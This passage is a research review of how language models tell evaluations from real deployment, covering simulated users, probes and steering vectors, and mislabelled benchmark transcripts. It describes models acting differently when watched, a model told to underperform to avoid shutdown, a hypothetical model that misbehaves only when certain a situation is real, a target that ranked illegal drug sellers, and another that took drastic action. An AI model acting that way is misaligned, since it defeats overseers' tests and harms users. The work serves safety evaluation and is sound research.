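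Critique refinement also changed how the targets behaved. In one scenario, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. This is explicit in the system prompt of the ordinary Petri version, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined version, the system prompt reads like normal retail software and the user sounds like a regular customer. There, Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, then stopped itself one turn later.

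Neither model's change in behaviour isolates the effect of evaluation awareness. Sonnet 4.6 may have behaved worse in the refined scenarios because it no longer recognised the test, but the refined request was also less blatant, and a model could miss the harm in it whether or not it recognised a test. GPT-5.5 behaved less badly in the refined scenarios, largely because they no longer contained the extreme provocations that had led it to take drastic action.

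### How simulated users differ from real ones

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with the people in 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They reduced each conversation to a task, such as writing a CV for an accounts assistant, and had a model pursue the same task with a chatbot. Some simulators had only the instruction to be "a human user", while others had a backstory suited to the task. UserLM is a model that other researchers trained on WildChat to write users' messages.

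The last two columns of the table show how far each simulator's mix of feedback and personal details was from that of real users, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Words per conversation | Gap in feedback | Gap in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no backstory | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2, no backstory | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
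| GPT-5.2 with a backstory | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The simulated users generally wrote more than real users, praised the chatbot more and volunteered more about themselves. GPT-5.2 was less realistic when given a backstory, apparently because it kept bringing the backstory up. UserLM came closest to real users overall, but its training data overlaps with the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage. The real users had talked to older chatbots, while every simulated user talked to GPT-4o-mini, so some of the extra praise may have been deserved.

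This matters for safety tests because a helpful user makes the test easier. A simulated bookkeeper might write, "I noticed that the account number is different from the one on last month's invoice, and I'm worried about fraud." A real one might paste the invoice and type "ok to pay?" A model that catches the fraud in the simulated chat could easily miss it in the real one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on success rates in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The people were paid to act out a script, so their conversations are evaluations too. Customers who had really missed a flight might be even harder to help.

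Simulators can still be useful for comparing assistants, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) supports using them as a low-cost substitute for human evaluation. But an assistant that does well with a cooperative simulator may not do well with real users, and Zhou and colleagues recommend checking a smaller set of tasks with people.

### Synthetic chats with a privacy guarantee

A provider could make simulated chats more representative by training the simulator on its private logs, but the simulator might then repeat a user's words. Differential privacy limits this risk mathematically. Let M be the process that turns logs into synthetic chats, and let D and D′ be two sets of logs that differ only in whether they include one particular person. The process is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs and whichever way round D and D′ are,

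P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 1, including someone's chats can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. This holds no matter how much an attacker already knows. The guarantee can cover single chats instead of people, but that protects someone much less if they have discussed the same illness in 200 chats.

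*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to these methods, describes private fine-tuning as the one that gives the best text when there is enough private data and computing power. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each person in a random batch, the software calculates how the model would have to change to predict that person's chats better.
2. It shrinks any change that is larger than a fixed limit, C, so that nobody has too much influence.
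3. It adds up the changes, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the model.
4. After many batches, the model writes new chats. The provider can generate as many as it likes without weakening the guarantee, because the logs play no further part.

The noise has little effect on what the model learns about common behaviour, but a large effect on what it learns about rare behaviour. Suppose each batch contains 10,000 people and the noise typically pushes the model by C in any direction. If 1,000 people ask about invoices, they can together push it by up to 1,000 × C, so the model learns about invoices. If one person's chats contain an unusual failure, they can push it by at most C, which is no more than the noise. Training for longer averages out some of the noise, but it also uses the logs more often, so keeping the same privacy guarantee requires more noise each time.

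A better method can't remove this limit entirely. Suppose the synthetic chats would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the failure if the logs left out the one person who experienced it. With ε at 1, including that person can raise the chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ, so any method that reliably reproduced the failure would break the privacy guarantee.

A provider can protect privacy with much less loss of accuracy when it publishes a count than when it publishes examples. If each person can change the total by at most one, a standard method with ε at 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. OpenAI's count of 32 replies flagged for extremism would still be useful with that much noise, provided that the replies came from 32 different people. A provider that wants to tell outsiders how common a rare failure is should therefore release a noisy count, because the failure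 is unlikely to survive in synthetic text.

### Labelling by resemblance

A judge who finds a simulated chat convincing has assessed only what the transcript looks like, not where it came from. Simulated chats are getting harder to recognise, so researchers might be tempted to treat the most convincing ones as deployment data.

Judges also make mistakes about real conversations. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare deployment transcripts, it consistently rated harmful WildChat conversations as the least realistic, although they came from real users. Filtering a dataset with this judge would remove the conversations that safety researchers most need.

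Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the errors depend partly on the judge's model family. Critique refinement adds to this concern because copies of the target criticise the auditor's drafts, choose between them and then judge the finished transcript. The auditor learns to remove the clues that model detects, but clues it misses can remain. Ahlqvist and colleagues partly addressed this by having GPT-5.5 judge the coding transcripts made for Opus 4.8, and vice versa. The gains remained, but the win rates and the ranking of the individual techniques changed.

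A judge also can't measure realism as a single quantity, because the ranking of two methods can change with what their transcripts are compared against. In a follow-up with Opus 4.7 and ordinary coding tasks, DISH transcripts were judged more realistic than Petri's in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but they beat real transcripts slightly less often than Petri's did (13.6% against 15.8%).

The best reply to these objections is that a test's inputs may not need to come from real deployment. A model can only judge where a text came from by the text itself. The blogger nostalgebraist argues that researchers can build tests a model believes are real, as long as the model would believe the input it would receive in the real situation they are worried about. If a simulated invoice request is identical to a real one, the model will approve the payment equally often in both cases. Similarly, Kissane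 and colleagues point out that a model is less able to behave well only in audits if it struggles to tell them from deployment.

I think this reply is right about identical inputs, but close resemblance gives much weaker assurance.

 The difference can be put in numbers. Let A be the accuracy with which the best possible judge could pick the simulated transcript out of a pair. The rate of any behaviour in the simulation can then differ from its rate in real use by at most

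2A − 1

If A is 0.5, the rates must be equal. If A is 0.62, they can differ by up to 24 percentage points. If a failure occurs in 20 of every 100,000 real conversations, a simulation could never show it and still satisfy the limit, unless A were below 0.5001. This is the worst case, in which the target misbehaves only when it recognises real use, but it is also the case that concerns people who worry about deceptive models. The best possible judge may also be much better than any model researchers have tried.

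Realism in a simulation is most useful for finding out what a model does in a particular situation. If a believable simulation leads a model to confirm a fraudulent payment, the developer has found a fault worth fixing, even though the transcript didn't come from real deployment.

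## Labels written into the prompt

Researchers who have neither real transcripts nor a simulator can tell the model which situation it is in. They write two prompts that differ only in one statement, such as "You are talking to a real user:" versus "You are talking to ...". These contrast prompts cost almost nothing, expose nobody's private details and require no consent.

The label is only as good as the statement, though, and both prompts are really evaluations.

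### From sixteen pairs to a probe

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote sixteen such pairs for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, and other teams have reused them. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, use the pairs as follows:

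1. They run all 32 prompts through a model and save one layer's activation at the final colon, when the model has read the whole statement.
2. For each pair, they subtract the evaluation prompt's activation from the deployment prompt's. Whatever the two sentences have in common roughly cancels out.
3. They average the sixteen differences and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v̂.
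4. To use the direction as a probe, they take the activation a at the end of a new prompt and calculate the score a · v̂, multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A higher score means that the prompt looks more like deployment.
5. To steer the model, they add α · m · v̂ to its activations as it runs. Here m is the usual length of an activation at that layer and α is the chosen strength. A positive α pushes towards deployment and a negative one towards evaluation.

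Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the average difference was (3, −4). Its length is 5, so v̂ is (0.6, −0.8). If an invoice request has the activation (1, 3), its score is 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8. Adding 2 × v̂ moves the activation to (2.2, 1.4) and raises the score to 0.2. Neither computing the score nor adding v̂ changes the model's weights.

Heidari and colleagues tested the probe on six open-weight models, with WildChat prompts as the deployment data and MASK, an honesty benchmark, as the evaluation data. Its performance depended heavily on the layer. Every model had a layer where AUROC was above 0.7, but at some other layers it was below 0.5.

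### Nguyen's probes on real prompts

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built their probes from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their preferred training set has 203 questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each appearing once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The probe is the average difference between the activations at the two answers. They had 480 probes to choose from, one for each combination of six kinds of training data and 80 layers.

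The best Yes/No probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on a public dataset of test and deployment prompts, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. A probe trained on part of that dataset did only slightly better, at 0.829.

The Yes/No probe also generalised best to other prompts. Nguyen and colleagues applied it, with the same threshold, to school maths problems, graduate science questions and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. To represent deployment, they used 500 prompts from WildChat and 1,000 from Alpaca. The probe was highly accurate on several of these sets. Alpaca is a poor example of deployment because another model generated its instructions as training data, so the WildChat result is better evidence.

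The probe tended to misclassify users' maths questions as tests, and the prompts it classified as tests often had more formatting. It flagged all the prompts in a test about insider trading but only 37% of those in AI Liar, a set of short scenarios that tempt a model to lie. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AI Liar resembles real situations more closely. A probe that responded mostly to length and layout could produce the same pattern.

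*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested that possibility on a smaller Llama model. The standard probe in the table was trained on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary chats. The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, so layout no longer indicated whether a prompt was an evaluation. Each figure is the share of prompts that the probe classified as evaluation.

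| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chats shared by ChatGPT users | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same kind of chats, rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise benchmark layout. Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the context instead, but its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts, so it may have learned only the quirks of those collections. The paired probe also classified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as deployment.

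Contrast prompts avoid much of this problem in training because the two sentences have nearly the same form. The problem returns when researchers test the probe on benchmarks and chats, where layout alone can produce a good AUROC.

### Steering a model to act as if deployed

If steering changes a model's behaviour in a test, researchers still need to know whether the new behaviour matches its behaviour in deployment. Hua and colleagues solved this by choosing the deployment behaviour themselves. They trained a model to write type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) in evaluations but not in deployment, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). The model also learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation.

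Steering the model towards deployment made it use fewer type hints in evaluations. The researchers had trained it to use type hints when evaluated, so they knew this change brought it closer to its true deployment behaviour. This is good evidence that steering can undo a response to a known trigger. A model that learned on its own to behave differently in tests might rely on other cues, and nobody would know its true deployment behaviour for comparison.

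Nguyen and colleagues had much less success. They told Llama to do badly on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge so that it wouldn't be shut down, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the loss, or about two percentage points. Telling Llama in a few added sentences of the prompt that it was deployed and needn't worry about a shutdown recovered 83%. Llama had been following an instruction to fail, and the added sentences removed the stated reason for it, so the recovery doesn't show that Llama believed them.

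The strength of the intervention may explain part of the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds strong probe signals in 35 models, but steering at a single layer barely changed behaviour in the three models it reports. Nguyen and colleagues also steered at one layer.

Even a large effect is hard to interpret without controls. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, as expected if its good behaviour had depended partly on suspicion. But according to an AI-written summary on gentic.news, when AISI tried this approach on another model, GLM-5, vectors from unrelated pairs of prompts had effects just as large. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that steering with a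 feature for Japanese emoticons, included as a control, recovered up to 21.8% of Llama's lost accuracy, while their best feature recovered 25%.

### A model that prints § when it suspects a test

Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model that would show, for each prompt, whether it had recognised an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose "X100" models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but keep printing the symbol.

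The table shows how often § appeared when the prompt identified the model as an X100. For the middle columns, the prompt also included a statement about the model's situation. The last two columns use steering vectors from the sixteen pairs instead.

| Prompts | No statement | "Undergoing capability evaluation" | "Deployed" | "Not currently being evaluated" | Steered to evaluation | Steered to deployment |
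|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

Telling the model it was deployed made little difference on exam questions, while telling it that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the symbol. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Researchers who use "deployed" and "not evaluated" interchangeably in their contrast prompts may therefore be measuring two different things.

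The team then checked whether probes built from the original Qwen model could predict the symbol. Just before the model began reasoning, the four probes from contrast prompts had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four sets of prompts, and all four probes were below 0.5 on WildChat. The sixteen-pair probe reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning puzzles, but every puzzle prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

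Yet the sixteen-pair direction worked well for steering, as the table shows. Heidari and colleagues similarly found that their probe scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, but that steering towards evaluation made such mentions more common. Steering a model along a direction can change its output even if its natural position along that direction doesn't show what it has recognised.

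The symbol is also an imperfect standard. For the later training, Donnelly and colleagues kept benchmark answers that contained § and WildChat answers that didn't, and some of the benchmark prompts stated that an evaluation was under way. The model may have partly learned which kinds of text should get a symbol. It printed § more often on prompts that the original Qwen had called test questions, but not on those where Qwen had suspected the user of testing it. Some of the errors attributed to the probes could therefore have come from the symbol.

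### Why a claim is not a provenance label

A model has to represent a sentence's meaning to read it, whether or not it treats the sentence as true, so the activation at the colon could encode "this prompt mentions a real user" rather than "a real user is waiting".

A reader might reasonably treat the words "You are talking to a real user" as evidence of a test, because real products seldom need to include them. Suppose 10% of tests contain these words, but only 0.1% of real conversations do. If tests and real conversations are equally common, a prompt with these words has about a 99% chance of being a test.

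The pairs also differ in whether they name a person ("a real user") or a machine ("an AI evaluator"), so the direction may partly separate humans from machines. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* similarly considers whether the effects of a vector built from human and automated graders might come from steering away from human review.

More varied sentences would reduce these side effects, but the labels would still record only what a prompt claims about its origin. Contrast prompts are best for finding candidate directions, which researchers then need to check against transcripts whose origin is known.

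### The case for worrying about deployment awareness

Most of this work is meant to stop models from recognising tests. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that recognising real use is the more dangerous ability.

Suppose a misaligned model recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves whenever it doesn't notice one. It will reveal its misalignment in about ten of every 1,000 tests. Now suppose it behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is certain that a situation is real. It will pass all 1,000 tests without recognising any of them. *Deployment Awareness*, an earlier version of the argument, supposes that the model is certain in 1% of deployment, which would give it 10,000 opportunities to misbehave in a million real conversations.

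In terms of probability, an observation o reveals deployment if

P(o | evaluation) ≈ 0

"You are talking to a real user" fails this condition because any evaluator can type it. The post's example of a better signal is a message that the model writes to a blockchain and then sees confirmed, which would be very expensive to fake. A long correspondence with a supplier, with many details that match public records, might be nearly as good a signal.

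Training a model on correctly labelled transcripts could backfire. If a developer fine-tunes it on thousands of transcripts marked "real" or "test", the model could learn which details only real transcripts contain, and later recognise real transcripts that have no label.

### The reply, and what would test it

The strongest reply is that capable models will learn to tell tests from deployment anyway, and that labelled training can remove the reward for behaving differently in the two. The developer would train the model to question the changed bank details under both labels, so a model that did so only under "test" would earn less reward.

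Heidari and colleagues provide some support for the first half of this reply. In two Olmo models whose training stages are public, the probe could already separate test prompts from chats before any post-training. It separated them better after the first stage of fine-tuning, and the direction hardly changed after that. Ordinary training can evidently sharpen the distinction, though some of what the probe detects may be layout. The result doesn't show how much labelled contrasts would sharpen it beyond that.

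*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models a developer who can't punish a misaligned agent but can set tests that resemble the real task. It studies how such tests can separate aligned agents from misaligned ones and discipline their behavior. An agent that can't tell whether it is in a test has a reason to behave well in the real task too.

That reason doesn't apply to situations that no test can copy. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that an evaluation has to be safe, while real deployment may give a model the power to do serious harm. A developer can train on invoice requests under both labels, but can't give an untrusted model access to a live banking system to see what it does. The reply is therefore convincing for everyday requests but weak for the rare situations that worry people most.

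In a comment on the Alignment Forum post, a co-author of OpenAI's study of metagaming questions whether "deployment" is the right thing to recognise. Deployed models still face monitoring and possible retraining, so a scheming model would care more about whether it could get away with misbehaving. For example, it might behave worse for a customer with strict data-retention rules because it expects fewer logs. The post's authors largely agree. On this view, labels for monitoring and for the consequences of an action would be more useful in training than "real user" and "evaluator".

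No published study seems to have tested the backfire directly. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same requests and reward the same behaviour in both, but show the labels to only one. If that copy became better at telling unlabelled real transcripts from realistic tests, the objection would be much stronger. To see whether the copy trained with labels would act on the difference, the developer could start with a model like Hua's, which already has a harmless habit that depends on being tested. The developer could then check whether the labelled training removes the habit or only makes it harder to trigger.

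## Mislabelled transcripts and what they do to measurements

An experiment on labelled training needs correctly labelled transcripts, which even researchers who specialise in evaluation awareness have found hard to assemble. Two teams have built collections that mix test transcripts with real ones to measure how well models tell them apart, but both collections contain disputable labels.

### Two collections and their scores

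Needham, Edkins and colleagues published the earlier collection in 2025, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. EvalDetectBench followed in 2026. The table draws on Li and colleagues' descriptions of both collections. The judges are the models that classified the transcripts.

| | Needham and colleagues | EvalDetectBench |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1,000 from 61 sources | 746 (413 evaluation, 333 deployment) |
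| Judge models | 9 | 12 |
| AUROC | Up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Questions | The same five for every judge | Up to five, chosen separately for each judge |

These scores can't show how much models improved in a year, because they come from different transcripts and questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the 0.95 on agent transcripts, according to a comment on Pimpale and colleagues' post, but it is one of the two weakest judges in EvalDetectBench, at 0.76 overall. Comparisons within EvalDetectBench are more useful, and in those each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

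The choice of questions affects the result too. Needham and colleagues picked five that worked well for GPT-4.1 at a reasonable cost. Li and colleagues searched for the best combination for each judge, using a fifth of the transcripts. This raised AUROC by up to 0.08, but didn't improve it for three of the six judges they compared.

Pimpale and colleagues' post is an interim report from the same project as the 2025 collection, and its labels had a more basic problem. Three of the researchers rated how realistic each of 198 samples seemed, then used the average rating as the "ground truth". They often disagreed, with correlations between raters of 0.38 to 0.67. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed much more closely, with a correlation of about 0.9. With such labels, a model loses marks for correctly recognising a test that fooled all the raters.

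### Doubtful labels in EvalDetectBench

Li and colleagues label transcripts by source, which is much better than labelling them by appearance. But this method still assumes that every transcript from a source should get the same label, which is questionable for several of their deployment sources.

| Source labelled "deployment" | Transcripts | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 30 | Real users wrote the requests, but researchers selected them for a benchmark |
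| Anthropic red-team prompts | 20 | People wrote them to provoke bad replies |
| Toxic-Chat and RealToxicityPrompts | 20 | RealToxicityPrompts is a test set, and the evaluation half includes it too |
| CDial-Bias | 15 | Researchers built it to study social bias in dialogue systems |
| SWE-Gym and OpenHands | 8 | Pimpale and colleagues list SWE-Gym as a benchmark |

The clearest cases of mislabelling are the red-team prompts and the SWE-Gym and OpenHands runs, which make up 28 of the 333 deployment transcripts, or about 8%. Counting every row as mislabelled would raise the share to 28%, but that is too strict, because WildBench's requests did come from people who wanted answers.

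Li and colleagues relabelled ten prompts from HackAPrompt, a public competition in tricking models, as evaluation. By the same reasoning, they should have relabelled the red-team prompts too.

### The model that wrote the transcript

EvalDetectBench's main finding is that a correctly labelled transcript can also distort the measurement, because judges react to the style of the model that wrote it.

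Li and colleagues took real coding sessions from DataClaw, written by six models, and had each of the six judge about 50 sessions from every writer. A session's score is the share of questions on which the judge labels it a test. All the sessions were real, so the scores should have been low whichever model wrote them, but they averaged 0.41 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. Every judge rated Opus's sessions the most realistic. Judges gave their own family's sessions nearly the same average score (0.498) as other families' (0.521), so favouritism doesn't explain this.

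The researchers then used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible causes. Differences between writers accounted for 11.25% of the variation, differences between judges for 27.08%, and particular pairings of writer and judge for 3.21%. The remaining 58% or so came from differences between individual sessions and from chance.

Even an effect of 11.25% can change AUROC a great deal. Suppose a judge scores two benchmark transcripts 0.7 and 0.5, every real Claude session 0.4, and every real Gemini session 0.6. Even with every provenance label correct, the same judge has a perfect AUROC of 1 against the Claude sessions and 0.5, the same as guessing, against the Gemini sessions.

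The effect can also change how the judges rank. One of Li and colleagues' comparisons excludes sessions that each judge wrote. This removes some of the most realistic sessions for a Claude judge but not for a GPT judge, so the Claude judge has the harder task.

People might bring different work to different models. To check this, Li and colleagues kept only the user's first message from each session and compared two versions, one with the original model's reply and one with a reply written by the judge.

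| Source of the first message | Score with the original reply | Score with the judge's own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 sessions | 0.569 | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4 sessions | 0.717 | 0.406 |
| Gemini 3 Pro sessions | 0.679 | 0.434 |

Opus's users sent the most test-like requests, but Opus's replies more than offset this. Replacing the replies reduced the writer's share of the variation from 2.8% to 1.0%, so Li and colleagues attribute the effect more to style than to subject matter. I find that plausible for opening exchanges, but the effect in these shortened sessions was only a quarter as large as in the full ones. Most of it must build up later, where differences in tools and agent software could matter as much as writing style.

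### Why replay doesn't remove the effect

In replay, the judge's own model writes the new reply. Li and colleagues tested whether this solves the problem. They removed the last few messages of a session and had each judge write replacements before scoring the result.

| Messages replaced | Share of variation due to the original writer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25% |
| 1 | 11.31% |
| 3 | 10.18% |
| 5 | 8.39% |
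| 9 | 9.86% |

Most of the effect remained even with nine messages replaced. Coding sessions can run to hundreds of messages, so nine replacements leave most of the original model's work in place. The replays also ran without tool calls, which may have made the replacements look odd for reasons unrelated to the writer.

This is a smaller problem when OpenAI replays conversations than when an outside researcher replays, say, old ChatGPT conversations with Claude. OpenAI usually continues one of its models' conversations with another of its models, and the two probably write alike.

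As a remedy, Li and colleagues recommend taking deployment transcripts from the judge's own family, or from a family with similar scores. This isn't always possible, especially for outsiders and for a developer whose model is the first of its kind.

### A correction that may owe something to ties

For researchers who only have a mixed pool, Li and colleagues offer a statistical correction, adapted from a method that biologists use to remove differences between laboratory batches. It works on the deployment transcripts:

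1. Sort them into groups by the writer's family and by whether they are chats or agent sessions.
2. For each transcript, calculate how many standard deviations its score s lies above or below its group's average.
3. Put it the same number of standard deviations from the average for the judge's own family. Call the result h.
4. Blend the two, with nine parts of the original to one part of the adjusted score:

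corrected score = 0.9 × s + 0.1 × h

Suppose a Claude judge gives a Gemini session 0.8. If Gemini sessions average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, this session is one standard deviation above average. If Claude sessions average 0.4 with the same standard deviation, the equivalent Claude score, h, is 0.6. The corrected score is 0.78, because the correction closes only a tenth of the gap between the families. Li and colleagues kept the correction small because some groups are too small for reliable averages.

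The correction was checked against AUROCs calculated only from sessions in the judge's own family. For all six judges, the correction raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 and brought it closer to that reference. The rank correlation between the two orderings of the judges rose from 0.83 to 0.89. A 5% blend produced nearly all of this improvement.

That is a surprisingly large benefit from such a small adjustment, and tied scores may explain part of it. With five yes-or-no questions, a score can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so many benchmark and real transcripts have equal scores, and AUROC counts each tied pair as half a point. The correction changes only the real transcripts. If it moves one from 1 to 0.98, every tie with a benchmark transcript at 1 becomes a full point, even though the judge gave the same answers for both transcripts. This would look like a sudden jump followed by a plateau.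 Li and colleagues could test this by lowering every real transcript's score by the same tiny amount, without any grouping, and seeing how far AUROC rises.

The published range of 0.76 to 0.89 is uncorrected, so this doesn't affect it, but the range does depend on the judges answering honestly. A model could hide its ability by giving wrong answers on purpose, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested for that.

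### Real traffic that is hard to classify

Labels are also disputed outside research collections. OpenAI's classifier labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT traffic as a test, largely because of homework and people trying out the model. The table applies the purpose-based definition of deployment to invented requests of this kind.

| Request | Label by purpose | What makes it easy to get wrong |
|---|---|---|
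| A student pastes in a homework question | Deployment | It reads like an exam |
| A teacher pastes in the same question to see whether a chatbot can do it | Evaluation | The text is identical |
| A new user asks for a sonnet about tax to see what the model can do | Evaluation | It reads like casual use |
| A developer sends a made-up invoice through a new product | Evaluation | It reads like office work |
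| A script sends 5,000 emails a day to be sorted | Deployment | It is repetitive and no person is involved |
| A company sends ten fixed questions each morning to check that its service works | Evaluation | It arrives with the company's real requests |

A single label may not fit a whole conversation. A cautious bookkeeper might first paste in an invoice from last year that turned out to be fraudulent, to see whether the chatbot notices, and then paste in one that needs checking today. The first message is an evaluation and the second is deployment. Labelling each message separately would solve this in principle, but the provider would have to know why the bookkeeper sent each one.

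A mention of grading doesn't prove that a transcript comes from a test. One GDPval task in EvalDetectBench is to produce a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, and the prompt includes a warning that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the warning as proof of a test. GPT-5.4 called the task practical, arguing that real work also comes with review criteria. GPT-5.4 was wrong about this transcript, but its argument is good, and a student's homework may well contain the same warning.

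Automated requests can be mislabelled because many people picture deployment as a person typing. Li and colleagues dropped one question that made this assumption, but some of the questions they kept still partly rely on it. One is whether the conversation represents "a real person trying to solve an actual problem". Another, which their search selected for four of the six judges, is about spontaneous phrasing, informal tone and reactive follow-ups. Requests from an email-sorting script have none of these features. A better question, selected for five of the six, is whether the main beneficiary is a requester, "human or system", or an evaluator.

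The search favours the questions that work best on the calibration transcripts. If those transcripts include few automated requests, the search barely penalises a question that fails on them, and that question could fail badly on a provider's API traffic.

### What random errors do to AUROC

Suppose a share e of the transcripts labelled "deployment" are really evaluations, and a share d of those labelled "evaluation" are really deployment. Assume for now that the errors are random, so mislabelled transcripts have the same distribution of scores as others of their true kind. Let A be the true AUROC.

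AUROC compares one transcript from each labelled group, so there are four possibilities:

| Labels | How often | Chance that the "evaluation" scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | (1 − e)(1 − d) | A |
| Only "deployment" wrong, so both are evaluations | e(1 − d) | 0.5 |
| Only "evaluation" wrong, so both are deployment | d(1 − e) | 0.5 |
| Both wrong | e·d | 1 − A |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives

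observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − e − d)(A − 0.5)

If the true AUROC is 0.95, e = 0.05 and d = 0, the observed AUROC is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.9275. A perfect detector would score 0.975 on the same data, so a researcher who saw that score might look for detector errors that don't exist.

The formula also gives a true score from a measured one. EvalDetectBench's best judge scored 0.89. If 8% of the benchmark's deployment labels were wrong at random and all its evaluation labels were right, the judge's true score would be 0.5 + 0.39 / 0.92, or about 0.92.

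Random errors shrink every judge's lead over guessing by the same proportion, so they don't change the ranking. In the example, an error rate of 5% lowers a judge's score by only 0.0225, while a poor choice of questions lowered the scores of some of Li and colleagues' judges by as much as 0.08.

### What the same errors do to a rare failure

Mislabelled tests can do far more damage when a researcher wants to know how often a model misbehaves in real use. Suppose the true rate is 10 bad replies per 100,000, and 1% of the log consists of deliberate attempts to provoke bad replies, a fifth of which succeed. The measured rate per 100,000 is then

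0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 209.9

That is 21 times the true rate. With the same 1% of wrong labels, a true AUROC of 0.95 would fall only to 0.9455. A log can therefore be accurate enough for measuring AUROC but useless for estimating the rate.

The obvious response is to find the tests and remove them. Suppose a provider has a detector that catches 99% of evaluations, about what OpenAI's classifier achieved on traditional tests, and wrongly flags 5.38% of real conversations. In a log of 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are evaluations, it flags:

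- 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 evaluations
- 0.0538 × 99,000 ≈ 5,326 real conversations

Only 990 of the 6,316 flags are correct, or about 16%. The detector's AUROC, by the formula for yes-or-no classifiers, is still about 0.97. The share of correct flags can be low despite a high AUROC because it depends heavily on how common evaluations are, and AUROC does not. For 90% of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5.38% to about 0.11%.

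The 16% is approximate, because OpenAI's 5.38% is the share of its whole log that the classifier flagged, and some of those flags may have been correct. If 1% of that log was evaluations and the classifier caught 99% of them, about 18% of its flags were right. The 99% catch rate is a more serious source of doubt, because the tests in a product's log are mostly people trying things out, and they look much less like tests than a benchmark does. If the detector catches only half of them, fewer than 9% of its flags are right.

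### Why real errors follow a pattern

The AUROC formula assumes that mislabelled transcripts are typical of their true kind. They seldom are. If all the "evaluation" labels are right, a more general version is

observed AUROC = (1 − e)A + e·q

where q is the chance that a correctly labelled evaluation scores higher than a mislabelled one. With A at 0.95 and e at 0.05, the result depends on what kind of test ended up in the deployment group:

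| Evaluations mislabelled as deployment | q | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions that a script sent to a public chatbot, more test-like than any other evaluation | 0 | 0.9025 |
| A random selection of evaluations | 0.5 | 0.9275 |
| A developer's lifelike invoices, which score the same as real requests | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last row is the most troubling. Lifelike tests leave AUROC unchanged, so the researcher can't detect them from that score, but they can still make an estimate of how often the model misbehaves badly wrong.

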